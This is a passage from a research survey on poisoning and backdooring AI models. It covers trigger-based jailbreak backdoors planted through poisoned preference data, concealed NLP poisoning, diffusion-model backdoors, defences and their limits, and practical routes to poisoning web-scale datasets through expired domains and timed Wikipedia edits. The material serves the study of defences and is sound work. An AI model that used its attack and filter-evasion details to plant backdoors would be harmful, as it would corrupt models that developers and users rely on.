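For generation, they fine-tuned language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 75,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. In the poisoned examples, they put "Now answer the question." before the request and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They wanted the model to give a harmful answer to any request that began with this sentence.

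The passage that presents the comparison describes the classification task only as sorting text into two classes and does not name the data set or the model. False labels train a classifier directly on the output the attacker wants, while the generator had to learn the behaviour from pairs of existing answers that the attacker could swap but not rewrite. The two columns may therefore differ in data, model size and training method as well as task.

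The measures differ too. For generation, a separate model trained on clean preferences scored the answers to 512 test requests, with and without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger lowered the score by more than μ + σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same drop in an unpoisoned model. If those drops are roughly normally distributed, about 16% of requests would count as successes without poisoning. Correcting for this would lower the 63% to about 56% and widen the gap, unless the classifier also made many errors by chance. When GPT-4 judged the generated answers instead, the rates were similar, at 51%, 52%, 66% and 64%.

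### A scorer and a generator with the same poisoned preferences

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied how the same poisoned preference data affected two models. The attacker added a trigger to some requests and marked the more harmful answer as the better one. The first model was a reward model, which resembles a classifier because it scores answers. The second was a language model trained to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

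Without poisoning, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs containing the trigger. Poisoning 0.5% of the preferences, or 212 examples, reduced this to 43%, and poisoning 5% reduced it to 28%. But the language model started giving harmful answers to requests containing the trigger only when the poison rate reached 5%.

This tenfold difference can't be attributed to scoring versus generating alone, because the two models learn from different information. The reward model learns directly from the false preferences. The language model learns only from scores for its own answers, so the attacker influences it indirectly. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, the reward model still preferred the safer answer almost half the time, so its scores put little consistent pressure on the language model to change.

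The 5% threshold also depends on the training. Raising the poison rate from 4% to 5% barely changed the reward model's accuracy (from 30% to 28%) but changed the language model's behaviour a lot. Rando and Tramèr point out that extra poison also makes the reward model more confident and gives the language model more triggered requests to train on. A rate of 3% was enough when they trained the language model for two passes instead of one, or when the attacker poisoned only requests about murder.

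Results also differ between studies that trained models directly on poisoned answers. When Rando and Tramèr used only supervised fine-tuning, the backdoor did not extend to new requests even when 10% of the training data was poisoned. But Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples to plant a similar backdoor in Llama 3.1 by fine-tuning. The two studies used different models and different poisoned answers. Results for attacks with similar goals vary so much that the 63% in *AdvBDGen* cannot represent text generation in general.

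### One method on three language tasks

*Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) applied the same method to a classifier and two kinds of generator. In the method's simplest form, the attacker adds examples that contain a trigger phrase and show the desired error. These examples are easy to find by searching for the phrase, so the researchers also made poisoned examples that don't contain it.

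Making this concealed poison is another two-level problem. To avoid training a model to completion for every candidate, Wallace and colleagues approximated training with a single step,

θ′ = θ − η · (gradient of the training loss on clean and poisoned data),

where θ denotes the current parameters and η the learning rate. They then calculated how changing each word of the poison would affect the attacker's goal at θ′, replaced one word, and repeated the process until none of the trigger phrase remained. One result was the ungrammatical "J flows brilliant is great", which helped make a classifier treat sentences about James Bond as positive.

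| Task | Intended error | Clean examples | Poison with the trigger phrase | Concealed poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentiment | Negative sentences about a James Bond film marked positive | 67,439 | 100% success with 50 examples | 49% with 50 examples |
| Writing text | Negative statements about the iPhone | About 50,000 | Starts to work at about 50 examples | Almost 20% with 150 examples |
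| Translating German | "Iced coffee" becomes "hot coffee" | 160,239 | 100% success with more than 30 examples | Over 40% with 150 examples |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that controlling the sentiment of generated text is harder than flipping a classifier's answer, and the second row supports this. They expected translation to be harder still, because each source sentence has only a few correct translations and the attack has to break this close link between source and translation. Translation needed more concealed poison examples than classification, even though the researchers relaxed the rules to let the poison contain the word "coffee". But when the poison contained the trigger phrase, the translator was at least as easy to poison as the classifier, despite having more than twice as much clean data.

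The attack's target may explain this better than the type of model. The translator had to learn one substitution for a fixed phrase, much like learning a label. The text writer had to learn an attitude that it could express in many ways, and people judged whether each of 100 samples was negative. The tasks also used different models, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the target from the effect of the model.

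Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) also attacked several tasks, in *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models*, and did not find generation clearly harder to poison. Their triggers were lookalike characters or sentences written by a language model. They report a success rate of at least 97% on a toxic-comment classifier with 3% poison, and 95.1% on translation with less than 0.5%. Each figure is for a single poison rate, so the results don't establish the least poison each task needs. But they show that a generator can be easy to poison when the attacker specifies the output.

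### The same poisoned pictures

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) poisoned diffusion models in the same way that Gu and colleagues had poisoned classifiers of road signs. They put a mark on pictures from several classes and captioned them all as one target class, such as "A photo of a garbage truck". They changed only the training data, whereas most earlier backdoors in diffusion models also required changes to the training process.

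From the same poisoned data, a classifier learns the probability of the target label given the attacker's mark, while a generator learns the probability of the mark given the label. Suppose there are ten classes of 1,000 pictures each, and the attacker marks 1% of the 9,000 pictures outside the target class and gives them the target label. All 90 marked pictures now have that label, so a classifier that fits the data gives it to every marked picture. But they make up only about 8% of the 1,090 pictures with the target label, so an ideal generator conditioned on that label would produce a marked picture about 8% of the time.

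The classifier results fit this reasoning. On ImageNette, a set of photographs in ten classes, a black-and-white square made a standard classifier choose the target class for 87% of marked pictures when 1% of the training data was poisoned, and for 99% when 5% was poisoned.

For the generator, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the poisoned pictures and used it to generate 1,000 pictures of the target class. The third column of the table is calculated from their formula, assuming that all classes are the same size. Caltech15 is a smaller dataset with 15 classes.

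| Data set | Poison rate | Marked share of the target's training pictures | Generated with mark, wrong object | Generated with mark, right object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

In the first row, the model drew wrong objects about as often as they appeared in its training data, and in the other rows somewhat more often. It also put the mark on correctly drawn objects, although no training picture combined the mark with a correct object. At 10% poison on ImageNette, 73.4% of the generated pictures contained the mark and 26.1% were normal. Pan and colleagues call this "trigger amplification".

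An ideal generator would not amplify the mark. Guidance, a setting that exaggerates the features distinguishing a prompt's pictures from other pictures, may be part of the cause. Only pictures with the target caption had the mark, so guidance should strengthen it. Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance increased amplification, but less than the poison rate did. Poisoning barely changed picture quality for other prompts, and on ImageNette, FID was 22.9 with or without poison.

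At poison rates below about 5%, most marked pictures showed the right object. So at 1%, the classifier was almost fully backdoored, while the generator mainly added a small square to otherwise correct pictures. The generator is still less safe in one respect, because its errors affect anyone who asks for a garbage truck, while the classifier fails only when someone puts the mark on its input.

Poison designed to fool classifiers can also fail on generators simply because they are a different kind of model. Pan and colleagues tried a clean-label attack that adds noise to pictures to make them hard to classify. The diffusion model learned to reproduce the mark but drew no wrong objects, because every training picture matched its caption and the noise had little effect on the model. Nightshade, whose designers optimised their changes against part of an image generator, did not have this problem.

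### A diffusion model used as a classifier

A conditional diffusion model can also classify pictures. The user adds noise to a picture, has the model remove the noise once for each possible class, and chooses the class with the smallest error. Researchers can therefore compare a generative and a discriminative model on the same task, with the same poison and the same measure of success.

Pan and colleagues compared a diffusion model with ResNet-18, a standard classifier, on CIFAR-10. At a 1% poisoning rate, the attack succeeded on 62% of marked pictures with the diffusion model and 99% with ResNet-18. At 5%, the success rates were 97% and 100%. The two models were about equally accurate on clean pictures.

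This is the best-matched comparison available for images, and it suggests that generative models may resist small amounts of poison somewhat better than classifiers. But the networks also differ in design, and the result comes from one trigger on one set of small images. The diffusion model was also easier to repair. Ignoring the largest 10% of its error values, which tend to lie around the trigger, reduced the attack's success at 1% poison to 14% and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points.

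### Poison that passes through a generator

When a developer trains a classifier on generated pictures, any trigger has to survive two rounds of learning, first by the generator and then by the classifier. *TEMPO-Diffusion* tests whether its own backdoor does, and two other studies compare triggers that survive with those that do not.

In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, the researchers added a trigger to all or half of the pictures in one class of CIFAR-10 and trained a diffusion model on the dataset with an ordinary loss. They then trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated pictures. The table compares this method with poisoning the classifier's data directly at the same overall rate. SIG and LC are relatively simple triggers, while Narcissus and COMBAT depend on finer detail.

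| Trigger | Direct, 5% | Through the generator, 5% | Direct, 2.5% | Through the generator, 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

When every picture in the class contained the trigger, the simple triggers lost no effectiveness, but the detailed ones became much less effective. When only half the pictures contained it, passing through the generator weakened all four triggers. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces the trigger less consistently in that case.

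Fine detail was an even greater problem for Stable Diffusion 1.5, which compresses pictures before learning from them. After ordinary fine-tuning on pictures with the COMBAT trigger, the backdoor in the final classifier worked only 2.5% of the time. The researchers raised this to 46.5% by redesigning the trigger and changing the loss function, so the successful version is model poisoning.

Pan and colleagues got a very different result when they trained classifiers on pictures from their poisoned generators. On ImageNette with 1% poison, replacing the original data with generated pictures cut the attack success rate for the square trigger from 87% to 0.7%. Their attack relied on marked pictures with false labels, and at low poisoning rates the generator mostly put the mark on correctly labelled objects. In *Data-Chain Backdoor*, the labels were already correct and the trigger appeared throughout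 the class, so there were no false labels for the generator to correct. The cleaning effect was also unreliable, since the success rate for a faint cartoon overlay on Caltech15 fell only from 83% to 48%.

In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) based an attack on a generator's failure to copy a trigger. They studied classifiers that learn a series of tasks and tend to forget the earlier ones. To prevent this, a developer can train a generator on each task and later use its pictures to train the classifier on that task again.

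The attacker adds pictures with false labels and a trigger whose pattern depends on the picture. As with other backdoors, the classifier links the false labels to the trigger and stays accurate on clean pictures. The generator learns the false labels but largely fails to reproduce the trigger. When the classifier is later retrained on the generated pictures, it learns the wrong labels for ordinary-looking examples.

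With handwritten digits, the attack reduced accuracy on earlier tasks to about 25%, while accuracy on the current task stayed near 100%. It poisoned a large share of the pictures. 25% had false labels, and another 15% had a trigger made for a different picture but kept their correct label. When each kind of poison made up 5% of the pictures, accuracy on earlier tasks stayed above 70% in one experiment but fell to 35% in another that used a different network.

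Kang and colleagues also measured how well a conditional GAN copied the triggers. It reproduced a fixed white square about as often as the square appeared in training. But when 90% of the training pictures had a picture-dependent trigger, only 40% of the generated ones did. A new classifier trained on the generated pictures had a backdoor success rate of 100% for the fixed square and about zero for the picture-dependent one.

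The difficulty seems to be learning how the trigger depends on the rest of the picture, rather than variation alone, since a GAN easily reproduced shapes with random colours and positions. Kang and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the generator's limited capacity but offer no proof. Larger generators might copy such triggers better.

### What a fair test would require

The evidence does not support a general rule that generators are harder or easier to poison than classifiers, and no experiment here varied only the type of model. Generators needed more poison when the attacker wanted open-ended behaviour, could influence the output only indirectly, or used a trigger too intricate for the model to copy. Making a translation model produce a fixed error was about as easy as poisoning a classifier.

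A fair test for text could train two copies of one language model on the same film reviews, one to label each review as positive or negative and the other to write a one-sentence verdict. The researcher would add the same trigger to some of the reviews, using the same ones for both copies, and reverse their labels for the first copy and their verdicts for the second. Both copies would also need the same learning rate and number of passes through the data.

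A single judge could then decide whether each output was favourable. The researcher could adjust the success rate after poisoning, s, for the rate b at which an unpoisoned copy makes the same error, using the formula (s − b)/(1 − b). They could then compare how many poisoned examples each copy needs to reach an adjusted rate of 50%, over several training runs and with different amounts of clean data. Repeating the test with one fixed sentence as the generator's target would show how much of any difference comes from the open-ended output.

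It is harder to set up equivalent tests for the two models with pictures, because a picture is the classifier's input but the generator's output. The classifier's trigger could be a mark on the picture and the generator's could be an unusual word in the prompt, with each trigger appearing in the same number of clean examples. The attacker should also be able to optimise the poison separately for each model, since reusing poison designed for a classifier would make the generator look more resistant than it is.

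## Tests of defences: what carries over from classifiers

A developer can screen data before training, change how the model trains, inspect or repair the finished model, or check the inputs it receives in use. Researchers designed most of these defences for classifiers, and many depend on something a generator lacks, such as a short list of possible outputs.

### Fine-pruning

A backdoored classifier may have neurons that respond only to the trigger, like the three groups that Gu and colleagues found in their road-sign network. To remove such neurons, a defender runs clean examples through the model, measures how active each neuron in a late layer is, and prunes the least active ones first. The defender then trains the model a little more on clean data to recover any lost accuracy. This combination, called fine-pruning, eliminated some backdoors in classifiers with almost no loss of accuracy.

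Ding and colleagues tried pruning on their poisoned raindrop remover in *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*. It made the cleaned pictures worse and did not fully remove the planted behaviour. After pruning, the model turned red traffic lights black instead of green, which is also dangerous. A likely reason is that removing a raindrop and recolouring a light use many of the same neurons, since both mean repainting a small part of the picture.

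Mohus and Li list fine-pruning as unsuitable for generative models, but results from Rawat and colleagues suggest that it can work on some of them. They pruned four backdoored GANs that draw handwritten digits. A GAN's input is random, so they could measure each neuron's activity on 10,000 generated samples without any clean data. Removing half the activations in one layer disabled every backdoor except the one planted with two discriminators, and it changed ordinary digits very little. These backdoors responded to a single latent code, which may make them easier to separate from normal behaviour than a backdoor that responds to every red light.

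Rawat and colleagues also trained a new generator to imitate each backdoored one on ordinary codes. This training leaves out the trigger code, so the new generator should not learn the backdoor. The squared distance between the triggered output and the attacker's picture rose from less than 0.5 to between 980 and 2,314. A clean generator's closest sample was about 1,820 from the picture by the same measure, so some of the new generators may have kept a trace of the backdoor. This method also takes a lot of computation for large generators.

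### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposes looking for poisoned training examples in a classifier's internal activity. In the stop-sign attack, for example, the network labels both speed-limit signs and stop signs with a sticker as "speed limit", but for different reasons. The defender records the activity of a late layer for all examples with one label, compresses it to a few dimensions and divides the examples into two clusters. Ideally, one cluster contains all the poisoned examples.

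When Ding and colleagues applied this to their raindrop remover, each cluster contained about half the poisoned pairs, as would be expected from random assignment. Plots of the activations showed no clear separation either.

A classifier's last layers reduce a picture to a small set of meaningful features, which a backdoor has to change to change the label. The raindrop remover has to preserve the whole picture, so its layers hold far more detail. Storing the activations for 800 pairs took 40 gigabytes, or about 50 megabytes a pair. In one attack, the added traffic lights covered less than 2% of each poisoned picture, a small change among all that detail.

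Ding and colleagues suggest training on small, randomly chosen crops instead of whole pictures. An attacker would then need more poison, and would have to put the trigger close to the object it affects, where an inspector might notice it. In preliminary tests, however, they could still poison some models trained this way.

### Searching for a target label

Some defences look for triggers by testing their effects. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* observes that an attacker has to repeat a trigger many times for a model to learn it. The method therefore lists words, phrases, sentence structures and styles that recur in the training data. Many are harmless, so it adds each one to other examples and checks whether the classifier then gives them all the same label. If so, the developer removes the training examples containing that element and retrains. On text classifiers,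 this cut the average attack success rate to about an eighth and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The search for repeated elements could also work on a generator's training data. The second step is harder for a generator, because the defender has to know what to look for in the output. A classifier with ten labels has ten possible targets, but a chatbot's backdoor could make it insult the user, recommend a product or insert a flaw into code.

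### Voting among separately trained models

None of these methods guarantees protection. Certified defences provide a mathematical limit on what a given amount of poison can do. In Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, the developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes a majority vote. Adding a poisoned example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. If the winning label has n₁ votes and the next has n₂, the attacker needs at least

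(n₁ − n₂)/2

poisoned examples to change the result. For example, if 70 of 100 classifiers vote for "stop" and 20 for "speed limit", the attacker needs at least 25.

This guarantee is hard to provide at the scale of recent attacks. Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. To ensure that this many documents could not change an answer, a developer would need more than 500 models, each trained on less than 0.2% of the data, even if all of them agreed on the answer. This assumes the worst case, in which a single document is enough to control a model.

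Voting also depends on clean models giving the same answer. Suppose eight clean models decline to answer a question, all in different words, and two poisoned models give the same false sentence. If the developer counts identical answers, the false sentence wins with two votes, because each refusal gets only one.

*SMSR* (2026) analyses this problem for AI agents when an attacker poisons their stored memories rather than their training data. If the most likely wording of a clean answer has probability p, the expected number of matching pairs among n clean answers is at most p · n(n − 1)/2. With eight answers and p = 0.001, this limit is 0.028, so even two clean answers will rarely match word for word. When the researchers counted verdicts instead of exact wordings, the attack's success rate fell by a factor of about 2.5, to 37.8%. Grouping answers into a few categories therefore helps, but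 it turns the task into classification.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends partition voting to generated text by having the models vote on each token. Changing one token also affects every later one, so a guarantee for a single token does not necessarily cover a sentence. The original voting method also counts any change as a failure, although many different words could begin a good answer. The new method, Targeted Partition Aggregation, instead calculates how much poison an attacker needs to cause any output from a predefined harmful set.

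For example, suppose 48 of 100 models predict "You" as the next token, 42 predict "Take" and 10 predict a harmful word. Four poisoned examples could be enough to change the most common prediction from "You" to "Take", which may do no harm. Making the harmful word the most common prediction would take at least 24. The paper extends the guarantee from single tokens to sequences, phrases and conversations, but the developer still has to define the harmful outputs in advance and run many language models.

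There seems to be no comparable guarantee for generated pictures. Separately trained image generators almost never produce identical pictures, and averaging the pictures pixel by pixel would produce a blur.

### Inspecting a generator

Rawat and colleagues tested several ways to inspect a generator that a company has downloaded from someone else. The simplest is to generate many samples and look for anything strange. A more targeted method searches for a latent code z that brings the output G(z) as close as possible to a suspected target, by minimising

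‖G(z) − x_target‖².

They used gradient descent with five random starting points. For each method, the table shows the smallest distance found to the attacker's picture, so a value near zero means the method exposed the backdoor.

| Attack | Million samples, MNIST | Search, MNIST | Million samples, CIFAR-10 | Search, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 1,820 | 821 | 1,078 | 263 |
| Two discriminators | 1,824 | 0.08 | 337 | 0.22 |
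| TrAIL | 882 | 0.10 | 857 | 0.51 |
| ReD | 1,814 | 0.002 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| ReX | 1,814 | 816 | 1,078 | 363 |

Looking through a million samples exposed none of the four backdoors. Searches that used the attacker's actual picture as the target found three of them, but a defender who only suspects that something is wrong would have to guess the target or look for unusual outputs in general.

The search probably missed ReX because the neurons added in the attack provided little gradient to follow. In the small GANs, a defender could instead detect ReX from the large blocks of zeros it left in the model's weights. In the much larger StyleGAN, the altered weights looked normal. Rawat and colleagues suggest that only a search of the outputs could reveal that backdoor, though the same kind of search had failed against ReX in both small GANs.

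All of this requires full access to the model. If a supplier offers a generator only as an online service, a few lines of code could return the attacker's picture for one particular input and leave every other output unchanged. Sampling would almost certainly never find that input.

### Checking a diffusion model while it runs

Chou and colleagues tested two defences against BadDiffusion, the attack that puts a trigger in the starting noise. According to Mohus and colleagues' summary, the first adds noise to the model's weights, which makes a poisoned model's output collapse, and the second limits the range of pixel values at every denoising step, which blocks the trigger's effect while preserving picture quality. To use the second, a defender must control the sampling program but doesn't need to know the trigger.

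*Backdoor Sentinel* addresses attacks on text-to-image models. A diffusion model's noise predictions normally change smoothly from one step to the next. The researchers found that a trigger causes a sudden change at some steps, as the model turns towards the attacker's target. They measure the mean squared difference between successive predictions and flag a prompt if, at any step t in the checked range, it exceeds

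μ_t + k_t · σ_t.

Here μ_t and σ_t are the mean and standard deviation of that difference for 500 clean prompts. The factor k_t ranges from 2.5, at steps where clean prompts vary most, to 6, where they vary least. An auditor needs the noise predictions but not the model's weights, so a company could allow the check without handing over its model.

The table shows how accurately the method distinguished prompts with a trigger from clean ones. Guessing would score about 50%. The last column shows the attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after repair.

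| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Success before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | 93.8% | 92.2% | 76.7% | 100% → 0% |
| BadT2I, longer trigger | 91.2% | 87.5% | 85.4% | 100% → 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 96.2% | – | – | – |
| EvilEdit | 74.4% | 66.4% | – | 46.8% → 4% |
| Personalised backdoor | 74.9% | 67.7% | – | 92.9% → 2% |

The method's average accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 86%, compared with 75% for the best earlier method. But it checks prompts rather than models, so it can reveal a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger. False alarms could also be a problem. If the method wrongly flagged 6% of clean prompts, a service that received one triggered prompt in 10,000 would get about 600 false alarms for each triggered prompt.

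To repair the model, the operator takes one flagged prompt and has a language model write 100 longer versions. These keep the original words, including the trigger, so the operator doesn't need to identify it. A separate reference model generates normal pictures for the new prompts. The operator then fine-tunes the backdoored model to follow the reference pictures and diverge from its own poisoned ones, but only at the steps where the anomaly appeared. This takes about three minutes on one A100 graphics processor.

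The repair almost eliminated the four backdoors tested, but for three of them it worsened FID on ordinary prompts. With EvilEdit, for example, FID rose from 36.3 to 44.4. The average FID hardly changed only because the model with the personalised backdoor improved a lot. The reference was a clean copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the model the researchers were repairing. They used it to repair SDXL too, but a company with an unusual model may not have such a good reference.

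An attacker who knows about the check can train the backdoored model to make smoother noise predictions. This reduced detection accuracy but also made the pictures noticeably worse. The check is also sensitive to ordinary settings such as guidance strength. If a user changes the guidance strength, the auditor needs new clean measurements made at that strength.

### A model that cleans its own training data

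*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (Wan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence against an attacker who controls only the training data. The models are given a picture and a question, and they answer by gradually filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The attacker adds a trigger to some training pictures and pairs them with false answers.

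The defender first trains a model on the suspect data, backdoor included. The model represents each picture as a series of tokens, and the defender estimates how much masking each one would change the first prediction of the answer. For token i, the estimated change is

½ · Δeᵢᵀ Jᵢᵀ F Jᵢ Δeᵢ,

where Δeᵢ is the change in the token's representation when the defender masks it, Jᵢ measures how strongly the model's outputs respond to that change, and F describes the spread of the predicted probabilities. The highest scores should include the trigger, because a backdoored model relies on it heavily from the start.

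The defender masks the highest-scoring tokens, has the model answer every training question again, and fine-tunes it on the new answers. The pictures with triggers stay in the data but now have normal answers. In the experiments, this removed the backdoor more effectively than retraining on only the clean examples. The attack success rate fell from over 90% to typically under 5%.

The method needs no clean data or second model, but the defender must have the whole training set and control the training. It would not help someone who has only downloaded a finished model. It relies on the model giving sensible answers when part of the picture is missing. With 45% of the picture tokens masked, the models kept about 90% of their normal performance on a standard test. Masking 75% sometimes made them refuse to answer, which is a problem if the attacker is trying to cause refusals.

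### Limits of data screening

Removing poison before training would avoid the need for repair. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) screens collections of pictures paired with text by looking for patterns across many examples. One test finds the ten pictures most similar to a given picture and checks whether their texts are similar too. If a picture of a dog comes with text about a cat, that text will differ from the texts of the most similar pictures. Other tests look for repeated phrases and check whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard then removes examples that rank as suspicious on several tests.

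Across 19 attacks, the defence removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. Nine of the attacks targeted models that generate text about images, and the defence removed at least 90% of the poisoned examples in each. After filtering, 13 of the 19 attacks had a success rate of 1% or less.

Even a high detection rate may not be enough. In one attack on a model that matches pictures with text, the filter removed 91% of the poison, but the attack's success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. This is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned documents. If a filter catches 98.4% of the poison, an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through has to submit about 16,000, which is much harder than submitting 250 but not impossible.

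In the one attack that Li and colleagues tested at different poison rates, the filter also missed the poison at every rate they tried below 5%. In another, an attacker who knew how the filter worked cut the detection rate to about 13% by alternating between two wordings. The filter also removed between 5% and 20% of the examples from collections with no poison.

*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) found that training data can pass screening for harmful content and still make a model misaligned.

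### Changes that leave the usual statistics alone

Associative poisoning can pass a check on how common each feature is, because it changes only how often two features occur together. A defender could compare pairs of features with a trusted clean data set, but the number of pairs grows quickly. Forty features form 780 pairs, and 1,000 form almost 500,000. With 780 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level, about 39 would give false alarms if the data were clean. Mohus and colleagues add that the attacker can choose features that nobody has labelled, which the defender would not think to check.

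FID takes covariances into account, so such changes can affect the score. But the commonly used version has 2,048 features, which form about two million pairs, so a change in one association may have little effect. If the reference set is also poisoned, a model that learns the false association matches it better.

### Where defence lags behind attack

Most of these defences look for a trigger or for the model's reaction to one. They offer little protection against attacks that need no trigger, such as changing the association between two features or putting a logo in pictures whose prompts don't mention it. Mohus and colleagues found no existing defence suited to the first of these attacks, which is called associative poisoning.

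Defences are also weaker and less tested on newer models. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, detection of EvilEdit fell from 74% on Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 66% on SDXL. *Backdoor Sentinel* tested only BadT2I on Stable Diffusion 3, partly because the other attacks did not fit that model's design.

The gap is especially wide for language models poisoned during pre-training. Souly and colleagues trained directly against what they had planted, which a developer cannot do without knowing what the attacker planted. Screening would also have to find extremely rare poison. In the largest training set Souly and colleagues used, the 250 poisoned documents made up a share about 30,000 times smaller than the 5% poison rate below which TraceGuard began to fail.

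## Observations of public datasets and deployed systems

In most poisoning experiments, the researchers put the poison in the training data themselves, whereas an outsider would first have to find a way to get it there. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured, without altering the datasets, how much of ten public image datasets an outsider could have taken over.

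### Pictures on expired domains

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses, with a caption or label for each, and users download the images from the original sites. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, someone else can buy the name and serve different images from the same addresses. The buyer can't change the captions or labels, which are part of the list.

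In August 2022 the researchers checked which domains had expired and were for sale. The table shows the minimum share of each collection that $1,000 would have bought, and how often people downloaded the whole collection. FaceScrub and VGG Face label faces with names, while the others have captions.

| Collection | Released | Pictures | Share for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
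| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 0.61% | 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | 0.17% | 3 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones were also exposed. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and the domains hosting 0.1% of its images were already for sale when it was released. For $60, an attacker could have bought domains hosting 0.01% of the images in either COYO-700M or LAION-400M.

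The researchers bought six domains from each collection and logged the requests to count downloads. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Their servers returned an error message instead of a picture, so nobody received poisoned data. The logs don't show how many of these downloads were used to train a model.

For LAION-400M, 0.05% is about 204,000 pictures. If these were a random sample, clean examples of any given word would still outnumber poisoned ones by 2,000 to one. An attacker would therefore do better to buy domains whose captions already mention the chosen subject, as the researchers did for their OpenCLIP experiment.

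### Edits to Wikipedia

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and instead publishes a copy of the whole encyclopedia twice a month. Making the English copy takes nearly a day and follows a predictable order, so an attacker could make a false edit to an article shortly before it is copied. Editors might soon remove the edit, but the published copy would still contain it.

Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of past Wikipedia edits without making any of their own. They estimated that at least 6.5% of well-timed false edits to the English edition would end up in the site's periodic snapshots. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison, with rates of up to 25.3%.

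These estimates ignore bans on abusive users and limits on how fast people can edit. In experiments, Souly and colleagues planted a simple backdoor with 250 documents. If 6.5% of altered articles made it into the copy, an attacker would have to edit about 3,800 to get that many in, and Wikipedia's editors would probably notice.

### What the maintainers changed

The researchers suggested that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every image, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. Six datasets added hashes, including CC3M, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download tool.

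The hash check also rejects harmless pictures, because the hash changes even when a website merely resizes a picture. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. A developer who enforced the check would discard 62% of the available pictures, most of them presumably harmless. Three collections released in 2023, after the study first appeared, did not include hashes.

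For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order, or waiting a day before releasing the copy so that editors could correct it. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the study reports no change to the procedure. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many language-model developers use, would be hard to protect with hashes or a delay because nobody has a trusted version of the pages to compare them with.

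These findings show that attackers had an opportunity to poison the datasets. The researchers also looked for signs of actual attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in CC3M, but its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in LAION-400M, but they inspected only a few thousand of the roughly four million domains with at least one changed picture. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

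### Poisoning by artists and activists

Some people poison training data openly, using tools such as Nightshade, which the University of Chicago released on 18 January 2024. Artnet News reports that people downloaded it more than 250,000 times in five days. According to University of Chicago Magazine's *Poisoning the machine*, Nightshade is meant to protect copyright by damaging models trained on pictures without permission. The same team's earlier tool, Glaze, has almost seven million downloads, but it is meant to stop a model from imitating one artist's style.

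The number of downloads does not show how many altered pictures reached a training set, because a user must first process a picture and post it, and a developer must then collect it without removing the changes. Ben Zhao, who leads the project, says a model becomes useless once 500 prompts have been poisoned, but the magazine gives no example of this happening to a commercial model.

A campaign called Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, states on its website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the campaign asks website owners to hide links to a nearly endless supply of code with deliberate errors. An anonymous source told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the organisers work for major US AI companies.

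At least one tool, *Discourse Poison Fountain*, makes it easy to join. This add-on for forum software puts hidden links to poisoned content on every page shown to visitors who haven't logged in. By default it also tells crawlers not to follow the links, so only those that ignore the instruction should collect the poisoned content.

Poison Fountain's faulty code has no trigger, so its effect should depend on its share of the training data, as in the experiments by Halder and colleagues. Landymore wrote that it was still unclear how many websites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the code.

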